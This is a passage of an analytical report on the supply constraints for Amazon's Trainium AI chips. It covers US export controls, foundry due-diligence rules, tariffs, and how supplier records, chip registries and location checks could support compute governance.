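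A rough calculation suggests that AWS is adding chips and power at about the same pace. At 1 to 2 kilowatts each, 1.25 million Trainium chips would need 1.25 to 2.5 gigawatts. A million Nvidia processors at about 2 kilowatts each would need another 2 gigawatts. The total of 3.25 to 4.5 gigawatts a year is close to the 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity that AWS added in 2025, and AWS needs some of its new power for ordinary servers. It is probably adding power faster now, since it plans to double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027. Even so, AWS can't have much unused data center space with power.

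Data centre construction is hard to speed up. Jassy said Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can put servers in it, so a shortage of space in late 2026 stems from decisions made in 2024. He said Amazon buys the servers only a few months before it needs them, which lets it match orders to demand. Amazon probably has less of this flexibility with Trainium than with Nvidia servers, because Trainium's wafers and memory have to be ordered well before the server exists, and Amazon itself places those orders for most Trainium3 chips.

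AWS still rents out its older chips, at higher prices than before, which is weak evidence that it doesn't have enough new chips to replace them. If AWS were short only of power, it would have a reason to replace Trainium2 with Trainium3, which does more work for the same electricity. But scrapping two-year-old servers would be unusual in any case, and customers may have contracts for them.

Higher prices, above all for memory, added about $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). That sum includes memory for ordinary servers. It shows that Amazon was willing to pay more for the parts it needed, but not that a lack of HBM stopped Trainium production.

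Wafers are the most likely limit on Trainium3 supply in late 2026. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, Morgan Stanley cited competition for them when it cut its forecast, and Amazon can't move the chip to another foundry. HBM is the next most likely limit, because all three makers have committed most of their output. Packaging looks like less of a constraint for Amazon, because Trainium needs only a small share of TSMC's packaging capacity and uses one of the simpler versions of CoWoS. Rack assembly probably delayed some chips during the summer, but several companies can do this work and expand within months.

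For AWS as a whole, power and buildings may be just as scarce as chips. Morgan Stanley attributed its cut partly to shortages of wafers and data-centre infrastructure. If TSMC offered Amazon twice as many wafers, AWS could probably use only some of the extra chips before it ran out of memory or places to put them.

Trainium4 could make power the main limit again. Garman said it would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3 while doing ten times as much 4-bit computing. If both figures refer to the same kind of work, each chip would draw five times as much power. The increase is probably smaller, because Amazon may have measured efficiency in another number format or for a whole system. But even at 2.5 times the power per chip, a data centre could power only 40% as many Trainium4 chips as Trainium3 chips.

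## Trade rules that reach the makers of Trainium

Trainium3 far exceeds the performance threshold for US export controls on AI chips. The controls have little effect on chips that Amazon installs in the United States, but they limit where it can send others. A related rule requires TSMC to check who designed each advanced chip it produces, which matters for Trainium because Alchip places some of the orders.

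### The performance test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a numbered list of goods that may need an export licence. AI chips come under entry 3A090. Its two main paragraphs, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for somewhat weaker ones, date from an October 2023 rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

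TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying operations per second by the length in bits makes different formats roughly comparable. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Trainium3 performs 2,520 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8, which gives 2,520 × 8 = 20,160.

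The threshold for 3A090.a is 4,800. Trainium3 is at more than four times that level, and Trainium2, with half the 8-bit performance, is at about twice. Trainium4 would reach about 60,000 even at the 8-bit target Amazon set in 2025.

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Two compute dies of 600 to 800 square millimetres each would give Trainium3 a density of 13 to 17. A version with one compute die would still fall under the controls, because its TPP would be 10,080.

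The 4,800 threshold still appears to be in force. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists it among the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's correction of February 2025. The bureau's latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Neither the rule's summary nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to it, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions a new figure.

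### Where Amazon can send Trainium chips

A company that needs a licence must get it from BIS before shipping the chip. US law covers Trainium even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American software and machines. The rules also apply when someone moves a chip from one foreign country to another or transfers it to a new user in the same country.

The table shows the position since November 2026 for a chip in Trainium3's class.

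| Destination | Amazon's own data centre | Sale to a local company |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence | No export licence |
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea | No licence in most cases | No licence in most cases |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but shipments must be reported | Licence |
| Gulf states | Licence | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

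AWS has data centres in all five countries in the third row, so the exemption for American companies is valuable to it. Amazon's plan to sell Trainium systems from late 2027 will be harder to carry out there, because shipments to Singaporean or Brazilian buyers will need a licence.

Exporting Trainium3 to China is more feasible than one would expect from its TPP. Rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in January allow case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Trainium3 is within both limits, with a TPP of 20,160 and bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second. The bureau probably set the limits with AMD's MI325X in mind, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

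The policy limits exports of a chip to China to 50% of the volume for American customers, and requires the exporter to check the buyer and US supply to be sufficient, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Amazon would struggle to meet the supply condition, since Jassy has said AWS can't meet demand in 2026. The policy also covers only commercially available chips, and Amazon doesn't yet sell Trainium. Trainium4 will be far over the TPP limit.

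Until November 2026, AWS could rent out its chips without needing an export licence for the rental. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

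Amazon would exceed that limit with 596 Trainium3 chips, a little over four of its largest servers, which hold 144 chips each. Morrison Foerster note that linked data centres count together, so Amazon couldn't stay below the limit by spreading the chips across them. Operators that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

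### Phytium and Alchip in 2021

Alchip learned early how much a US decision could hurt a design-service company. In April 2021, BIS added Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List (Federal Register, 2021), which means suppliers need a licence to send them US-controlled goods.

Phytium provided about 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020. Alchip halted shipments to Phytium and all planned production for it, and warned that Alchip's 2021 revenue could fall by as much as 25%, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. By the following Wednesday, Alchip's shares had lost more than a third of their value, according to NTD's *Taiwan Says Its Chip Firms Will Adhere to New US Rules*.

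It wasn't clear that Alchip had to stop. BIS hadn't applied the rule it used against Huawei, a stricter one that covers foreign-made chips produced with American technology. A person familiar with the matter said Phytium could keep buying from TSMC, according to Caixin Global's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021). Alchip was still collecting documents for its American lawyers to work out whether the products came under US rules, and said it would get a permit if necessary.

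Feng and Pan (2021) reported in *US-China tech war*, citing a single source, that TSMC also suspended new orders from Phytium. In a public comment quoted in Asia Business Daily's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*, TSMC said only that it followed the law and export rules.

Both companies probably thought that a possible violation would hurt them more than losing one customer, though that loss was a large one for Alchip. Enforcement worked quickly because Alchip knew whose chip it was handling and chose to stop. A less careful design-service company might have kept ordering in its own name, and TSMC would then have had to find out for itself who the final customer was.

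Alchip earned most of its 2025 revenue from North American customers, so it now has even more to lose from a dispute with the US government.

### Sophgo and the Huawei processor

In October 2024, a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Beijing-based chip designer, turned up in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which the US later put on the Entity List, according to Taiwan News. Sophgo denies doing business with Huawei. In 2020, the US had blocked foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei, so Huawei couldn't legally have ordered the dies itself.

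On paper, Sophgo was TSMC's direct customer, not a design-service company working for Huawei. But TSMC faces a similar difficulty whenever a company such as Alchip orders wafers for someone else. TSMC knows who pays and can inspect what it manufactures, but it relies partly on other companies to identify the final user.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule on foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It released the rule together with new Entity List entries for companies in China and Singapore, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025).

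Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold. Customers could also lie about a chip's performance, and their contracts could stop the foundry from studying the design files. Even an honest foundry could miss a powerful product if another company later packaged several modest dies together.

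BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that are easier to check. A foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it uses a 16/14-nanometre process or anything smaller, or if its transistors are non-planar, meaning that they rise above the silicon surface. This description comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. There were originally three ways to overcome the presumption:

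- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count.

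None of these can free Trainium3 from export controls, because it actually exceeds the performance threshold. Amazon's approval is still useful because of a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies move controlled chips for development, production or storage in most countries without an individual licence. For chips under 3A090.a, the exception is available only if an approved or authorised company designed them.

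Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule keeps this exception for American companies. The exception could help if Amazon wants Trainium racks built in Malaysia, where the server maker Wiwynn has been investing, because shipping such chips there now requires a licence. But it might not cover shipments to Wiwynn's factory, because Wiwynn is Taiwanese.

The first list of 33 approved designers includes Amazon and Marvell but not Alchip. TSMC is one of 24 approved packaging companies, along with Intel, Amkor and ASE. BIS can add companies to both lists, so Alchip may have gained approval since.

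### Alchip's position under the rule

BIS made lists for designers and packagers but none for design-service companies. It is therefore somewhat unclear who counts as Trainium3's designer, since Annapurna wrote the logic and Alchip did the layout. The designer is clearer for the Mariana chips, because Amazon both designs them and buys the components. TSMC's customer for the Anita chips is Alchip, but TSMC could reasonably treat Amazon as their designer too if it had evidence that the order was for Amazon.

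If Alchip counts as the designer and still lacks approval, it needs to be "authorised". This status is open to designers headquartered in Taiwan or many countries friendly to the US, if they aren't located in China or another arms-embargoed country and have no parent company headquartered in one. Alchip is based in Taipei and appears to qualify.

An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, including product names and the quantity sold, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. BIS could receive an exact count of Anita chips, which analysts have to estimate from Alchip's accounts. Foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers such as Amazon, so BIS wouldn't get a count of Mariana chips this way.

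### What changed in 2026

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Originally, any qualifying designer was to have it automatically until 13 April 2026. Six days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied for full approval, and the status ends 180 days after the application.

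This timetable could affect Trainium4. If Alchip applied on the last day and BIS took more than 180 days to decide, Alchip's status would lapse at the end of June 2027, just before Amazon wants the first servers in production. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers, and Alchip has a strong reason to seek approval. Amazon could also avoid the problem by ordering all the wafers itself.

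The November rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two routes based on transistor counts are now closed to designers from China and other countries of concern, and also to those from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A designer is also excluded if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using Southeast Asian shell companies and splitting AI chips into dies small enough to pass.

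TSMC responded immediately by telling staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

The foundry rule is therefore still in force and stricter than before. Its effect in the first two years is harder to judge. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until 19 November, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A member of the US House has also called on the government to enforce its rules on chipmakers' customer checks, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

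TSMC's new checks cover the customer's owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, and also apply to orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan. The checks could add paperwork for Anita chips, but they are unlikely to delay Trainium by much because Amazon is easy to verify. They would be a bigger obstacle for any Chinese designer that still wanted to order from TSMC through Alchip.

### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

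*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list of controlled goods. The rule covers stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each Trainium3 stack supplies about 1,230 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 11. A manufacturer would have to cut the stack's bandwidth by more than 80% to get below the limit.

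These controls restrict sales to China and other arms-embargoed countries. SK Hynix and Micron can still send memory stacks to TSMC in Taiwan without a licence. Once TSMC has packaged the memory with Trainium's compute dies, the product counts as a processor under the rules and is subject to the TPP test.

Amazon probably gains slightly from the HBM controls, because Chinese chip designers can't freely compete for the same memory. The gain is hard to see because the three leading-edge HBM makers have already committed most of their output. The controls affect China more, because a designer that gets compute dies from a domestic foundry still needs HBM to turn them into a competitive AI chip, and all three makers have to follow the US rules.

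### Tariffs on imported chips

Amazon has to import most of the Trainium chips it uses in the United States, so American tariffs could raise their cost, though the tariffs have probably had little effect so far. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

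The Section 232 tariff applies to products that have one of three customs codes and fit performance specifications in an annex, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Trainium3 may fall outside those specifications, and chips for American data centres are exempt in any case. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the target as chips not intended for use in the United States, which in practice means chips that enter the country and leave again.

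*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the US under the exemption in the first half of 2026, with little or no tariff paid. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government hadn't published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

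If Amazon imported 1.25 million Trainium chips a year at SemiAnalysis's price of $20,000 to $25,000 each, a 25% tariff would cost it roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year. The real cost would probably be lower, because customs authorities normally base a duty on the price the importer pays, and SemiAnalysis's figure may include a margin for Amazon on top of what it pays its suppliers.

Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the US. TSMC looks like an obvious candidate for an exemption because it has factories in Arizona. After a US-Taiwan trade and investment deal in January 2026, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration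 Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reported in September that Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion under the agreement.

If the exemption applies to manufacturers, TSMC's investment could protect Trainium, but if it applies to importers, Amazon might need a manufacturing commitment of its own.

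In July 2026, the US announced a separate 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. The duty is part of a measure covering 60 economies, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier said the rate isn't final and depends on a second investigation, into alleged excess manufacturing capacity, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). It is uncertain whether the duty covers Trainium servers. If it did, the chips in a 32-chip Trainium3 rack would cost Amazon another $64,000 to $80,000 at SemiAnalysis's prices.

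## Whether shared suppliers give governments leverage over Amazon's chips

Governments could use Amazon's suppliers to count new Trainium chips, and the US or Taiwan could halt production by blocking TSMC's work for Amazon. The suppliers are much less useful for finding out who uses the chips, because Amazon keeps them in its own data centres and rents them out.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the general case for this kind of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can govern computing power more easily than data, algorithms or talent because it has four properties:

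- It is detectable, since large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry data centres.
- It is excludable, since nobody can use a chip without possessing or renting it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control several of the steps.

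These properties could help governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets chips and enforce rules. The argument is about industrial-scale computing, and Sastry and colleagues accept that some dangerous models may need so little computing power that such controls would miss them.

### The four properties applied to Trainium

Trainium sites are easier to detect than the systems described in 2024, which had tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts. Amazon's three campuses for Anthropic were planned for more than a gigawatt, and satellite images show sites of that size while still under construction. But the buildings follow AWS's ordinary design, so an observer can't tell from above whether they hold Trainium, Nvidia chips or general-purpose servers. The power supply gives only an upper limit on the number of chips.

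As long as AWS holds every chip, it can cut off a customer in minutes by closing the account. But any model the customer has already trained can be copied and run on other hardware.

Excluding Amazon is harder because a supplier can withhold new chips, but the installed ones would keep running. Withholding new chips would also take time to have an effect. If TSMC stopped starting wafers for Amazon, chips already in the factory would keep arriving for months. If it stopped packaging Amazon's chips, deliveries would end after about eight weeks, based on Epoch AI's assumption about packaging time.

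Trainium chips can in principle be counted, but Amazon seldom says how many it has. PoweredbyAI's figure of 1.4 million chips for March 2026 combines three generations with very different computing power. By total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in export controls, a million Trainium2 chips equal 500,000 Trainium3 chips, or about 167,000 Trainium4 chips if Trainium4 meets Amazon's 2025 target. A regulator would therefore need a separate count for each generation.

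Sastry and colleagues note that US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trainium depends on TSMC, which had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for 10-nanometre and smaller nodes in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. Design partners are easier to replace. Amazon replaced Marvell with Alchip within one generation, so a government that controlled only one design partner could probably delay a chip but not end the Trainium line.

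### How Trainium differs from Nvidia's chips

Sastry and colleagues also list Nvidia among the concentrated points in the supply chain, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Custom chips reduce the leverage governments gain by regulating Nvidia, because a rule that applied only to Nvidia would not cover roughly a million Trainium chips a year.

Designing Trainium lets Amazon avoid Nvidia's prices, but it doesn't remove the chokepoints further up the supply chain, because both companies depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers. A government that can give orders to TSMC therefore still has leverage over Amazon's chips.

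Nvidia sells its chips to server makers, cloud companies and resellers in many countries. Analysts can track those sales through its published revenue, but each additional owner creates another opportunity for chips to be diverted. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Amazon, however, normally keeps ownership of its Trainium chips and moves them from the factory to its own buildings, so there are no public sales to count and far fewer opportunities for smuggling.

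A stolen Trainium chip would also have been of little use, because it needs Amazon's boards and software. But the software is becoming easier to get. Patel and colleagues report that AWS is open-sourcing much of it, including the code that connects Trainium to PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, and the compiler for AWS's own programming language. AWS wants to attract developers, but the same code would help anyone who obtained diverted chips.

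The first check on Nvidia's chips is on the buyer, but with Trainium, AWS has to check the renter, who never needs to touch the hardware and may sign up through a shell company. AWS can watch how a customer's usage and payments change over time and cut off access if something looks wrong. But it earns money from the customers it is checking, and outsiders can't easily judge how well it checks them. The November 2026 rule on remote access legally requires this check for large rentals to companies based in China.

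Amazon's planned sales of complete systems from late 2027 will make part of the Trainium business look more like Nvidia's. Jassy has described it as a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot. If Amazon reported the sales separately, each billion dollars would represent at most 40,000 to 50,000 Trainium3 chips at SemiAnalysis's prices, and fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of the system. Outsiders could then roughly count the chips sold for the first time. But AWS would lose direct control over those chips. Amazon would check the buyer, and the buyer would have to check anyone it rented the chips to.

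*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes limiting how many chips are sold directly to small buyers and promoting cloud access, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that governments can track. Amazon's plan to sell chips directly would conflict with this most if the chips went to many small buyers. At 32 chips per rack, 100,000 Trainium3 chips fill 3,125 racks. Inspectors could check five customers with 625 racks each much more easily than 300 customers with about ten each.

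Keeping chips in the cloud also gives more power to AWS and a few similar companies. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance.

### What each supplier could report

No single supplier sees the whole life of a Trainium3 chip, but together they could give a regulator a good count.

| Company | What it could report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
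| TSMC (wafers) | Wafers by customer and mask set | Losses after the wafer leaves the factory |
| TSMC (packaging) | Good CoWoS assemblies, two per chip | Where the chips are installed |
| SK Hynix and Micron | HBM stacks by buyer and delivery address | Which chip each stack goes into |
| Alchip | The end customer, the chip's abilities and Anita deliveries | The number of Mariana chips, unless Amazon shares it |
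| Server assemblers | Serial numbers of chips and racks, shipping addresses | Who rents the chips |

Wafer numbers alone are a poor guide to chip output. At the 14 to 31 chips per wafer calculated earlier, 50,000 wafers could yield 700,000 to 1.55 million Trainium3 chips. TSMC could narrow this range considerably by also giving the die size and test results.

A regulator could better estimate how many chips Amazon gets by counting memory stacks. Each assembly uses two stacks and each chip uses two assemblies, so four million stacks are enough for 980,000 chips if 2% of the assemblies fail. But the same kind of stack can go into other companies' processors, so the regulator would need to know how many the packaging line used for Trainium.

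The number of good assemblies is the most useful single figure because every Trainium3 needs exactly two. But a regulator who mistook each assembly for a complete chip would double the chip count.

Comparing the figures would reveal more than any one of them. Suppose TSMC's tests found enough good dies for 1.2 million chips, at two dies per chip, but it packaged only enough for a million. A regulator could then ask whether the other 400,000 dies were in storage, had been scrapped, or had gone to another packaging company.

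A design-service company such as Alchip normally knows whose chip it is working on and roughly how powerful the chip will be, because it works from the customer's code and agrees the specification with the customer. TSMC can count what it makes but may not know who will use it, as the Sophgo case showed. A regulator couldn't rely on the design-service company's word alone, because the company wants to keep its customer. TSMC's wafer records would let the regulator check the quantities, but not the customer's identity.

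### Missed and double-counted chips

Amazon buys Trainium3 chips through two routes, which could easily distort a count of them. Suppose TSMC makes a million chips in a year, Annapurna buys 700,000 of them directly (Mariana), and Alchip buys the other 300,000 and resells them to Amazon (Anita).

| Records the regulator adds up | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips TSMC makes on Amazon's orders | 700,000 | Misses every Anita chip |
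| Chips that Alchip delivers, plus all chips Amazon receives | 1.3 million | Counts Anita chips twice |
| Chips that Alchip laid out, plus all chips Amazon receives | 2 million | Counts every chip twice |
| Chips TSMC makes on both companies' orders, sorted by end customer | 1 million | Correct |

A regulator that tracks only Amazon's direct orders would also underestimate growth. If Alchip's share rose from a fifth to a third, as Morgan Stanley expects, and total output rose from 1 million to 1.5 million chips, Amazon's direct orders would rise from 800,000 to 1 million. The regulator would see 25% growth, although total output had grown 50%.

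The current US foundry rule could produce the reverse error, a count of the Anita chips without the Mariana ones.

A serial number for each finished chip would solve most of these problems. If TSMC assigned the number at packaging, and Amazon, Alchip and the server assembler all used it in their reports, a regulator could tell that the four records referred to the same chip. The regulator could also use the number to track chips sold to outside buyers after 2027.

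### Objections to relying on suppliers

Only a few governments have leverage over Amazon's chips through its suppliers. The US can restrict TSMC because TSMC's factories use American technology, and Taiwan can because most of those factories are on its territory. South Korea is home to two of the three memory makers, and companies in Japan and the Netherlands supply essential machines and materials. Most other governments lack this leverage. Brazil, for example, could regulate an AWS data centre in São Paulo, but it has no practical way to stop TSMC from making Trainium wafers.

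This objection is largely correct. Taiwan is also unlikely to use its power against Amazon, since it relies on the US for its security and TSMC relies on American customers. And the US government doesn't need TSMC's help to regulate a company based in Seattle, so supplier records are mainly useful to it for checking what Amazon says. The records would be more useful in an international agreement, because other countries would want evidence that didn't come only from Amazon or the US government.

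Another weakness is that supplier controls apply only to new chips, and Amazon already has about two million Trainium chips. If a registry began at that point and Amazon added 1.25 million chips a year without retiring any, the registry would cover 38% of the chips after one year and 56% after two. Newer chips are faster, so coverage of computing power would grow more quickly. If all the old chips were Trainium2 and all the new ones Trainium3, the registry would cover 56% of computing power after one year and 71% after two.

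*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to exceed a computing threshold without the regulator noticing. A government could account for most of the older Trainium chips by requiring Amazon to declare what it owns and comparing the declaration with TSMC's past shipments. The same check would take far longer for Nvidia's older chips because they belong to so many companies.

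Restrictions also give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains, a risk that Sastry and colleagues call decoupling. China is already doing so. In July 2026 Beijing denounced American plans for tighter chip controls (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese progress in advanced chips or memory reduces the leverage that existing chokepoints provide.

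This argument is stronger against blocking chips than against counting them. A company is unlikely to leave TSMC just because TSMC has to file a report. Leaving would also do little to put Amazon beyond governments' reach, since the only realistic alternatives for its main compute die are Samsung and Intel, which are based in South Korea and the US.

The concentration of suppliers that makes government control possible also makes the chip supply vulnerable. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would cut off new Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors at the same time, so Anthropic gets little protection from using both Trainium and TPUs.

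Spreading TSMC's factories across more countries would reduce the danger. Chips would be no harder to count, because TSMC would have the same customer records in Arizona as in Taiwan, but they would be harder to block. If TSMC could make enough of Amazon's wafers in Arizona, Taiwan's government would lose most of its power to stop them.

Detailed reports would expose trade secrets, so suppliers have their own reason to object. A rival that saw monthly wafer orders could work out when Amazon planned to launch a chip and how many it expected to need. Wafer and packaging figures together would also reveal yields. The numbers could move Alchip's share price.

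A national agency can limit this harm by keeping the details confidential and publishing only delayed totals. Governments already hold similar information in customs and tax records. An international registry is harder, because Amazon's data might reach foreign governments that support its competitors. Sharing only totals would protect Amazon better, but nobody could use them to find chips counted twice, so some trusted body would still need to see the serial numbers.

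### Proposals for chip registries

Recent proposals for chip registries differ in who must report, which largely determines whether they cover chips that a cloud company designs for itself.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is the proposal that most clearly covers Trainium. It proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at the point of manufacture, expressly including Google's TPUs and other application-specific chips above a computing threshold, a category that includes Trainium. The registry would record each chip's owner, location and declared purpose, and outside auditors would visit large data centres.

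*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would make chip owners and data-centre operators responsible for registering chips, so Amazon would have to register Trainium even though nobody had bought it. The requirement would also cover chips already installed. According to the paper, such a registry is feasible in less than a year. The paper also suggests registering data centres that use more than about one megawatt, which is enough for roughly 16 to 31 racks of Trainium3.

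*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is less clear about chips that a company makes for its own use. Under its proposed registry, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of state-of-the-art chips, from the factory to the data centre to destruction. Amazon moves chips from Annapurna to AWS without selling them, and it might argue that this isn't a transfer. TSMC's delivery to Amazon or Alchip almost certainly would be one, so the registry would probably cover Trainium, but a sentence explicitly including chips made for a company's own use would remove the doubt.

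*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction. It argues that enforcement is practical because the world had fewer than two dozen factories for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Its discussion of metering (recording how much computing a chip does) draws on performance counters in Nvidia's H100. Regulators would need to ask Annapurna whether Trainium has suitable counters.

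### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Large-scale smuggling has made location verification a leading proposal for enforcing export controls, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the most technical version, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

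distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow response proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

For chips inside AWS, it is usually less clear who is using them than where they are. A ping could confirm that a Trainium server was in Malaysia, but a Chinese company might still be using it remotely.

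The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding the act and related measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last that lawmakers needed to include the measures.

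*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a detailed version. A Republican congressman offered the amendment for the House defence bill in June, and the final wording may differ. The June text covers data-centre chips classified under 3A090, whoever designed them, so it covers Trainium2 and Trainium3. But it applies only when a company exports chips or moves them between or within foreign countries. It expressly excludes chips in the United States, where Project Rainier is.

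AWS could meet the requirements abroad fairly easily. An earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required a location verification mechanism before export. The June 2026 version also accepts on-site audits, or regular statements by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. A company that relies on these statements must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, as AWS does in its own data centres.

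The bill's requirements would be harder to meet for chips Amazon sells to outside buyers, because Amazon would no longer control them. A foreign buyer would need audits, pings or recognition from the Commerce Department as a reliable company. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirements would be due by December 2027, around the time Amazon plans its first deliveries.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but Faisal reports that it has since said it will require specialist AI chip rental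 customers outside the US to install tracking software. Neither statement establishes whether Trainium could meet the requirements. However, the June text doesn't allow the government to demand physical changes to the hardware for location checks, so Amazon could comply without altering Trainium4's layout.

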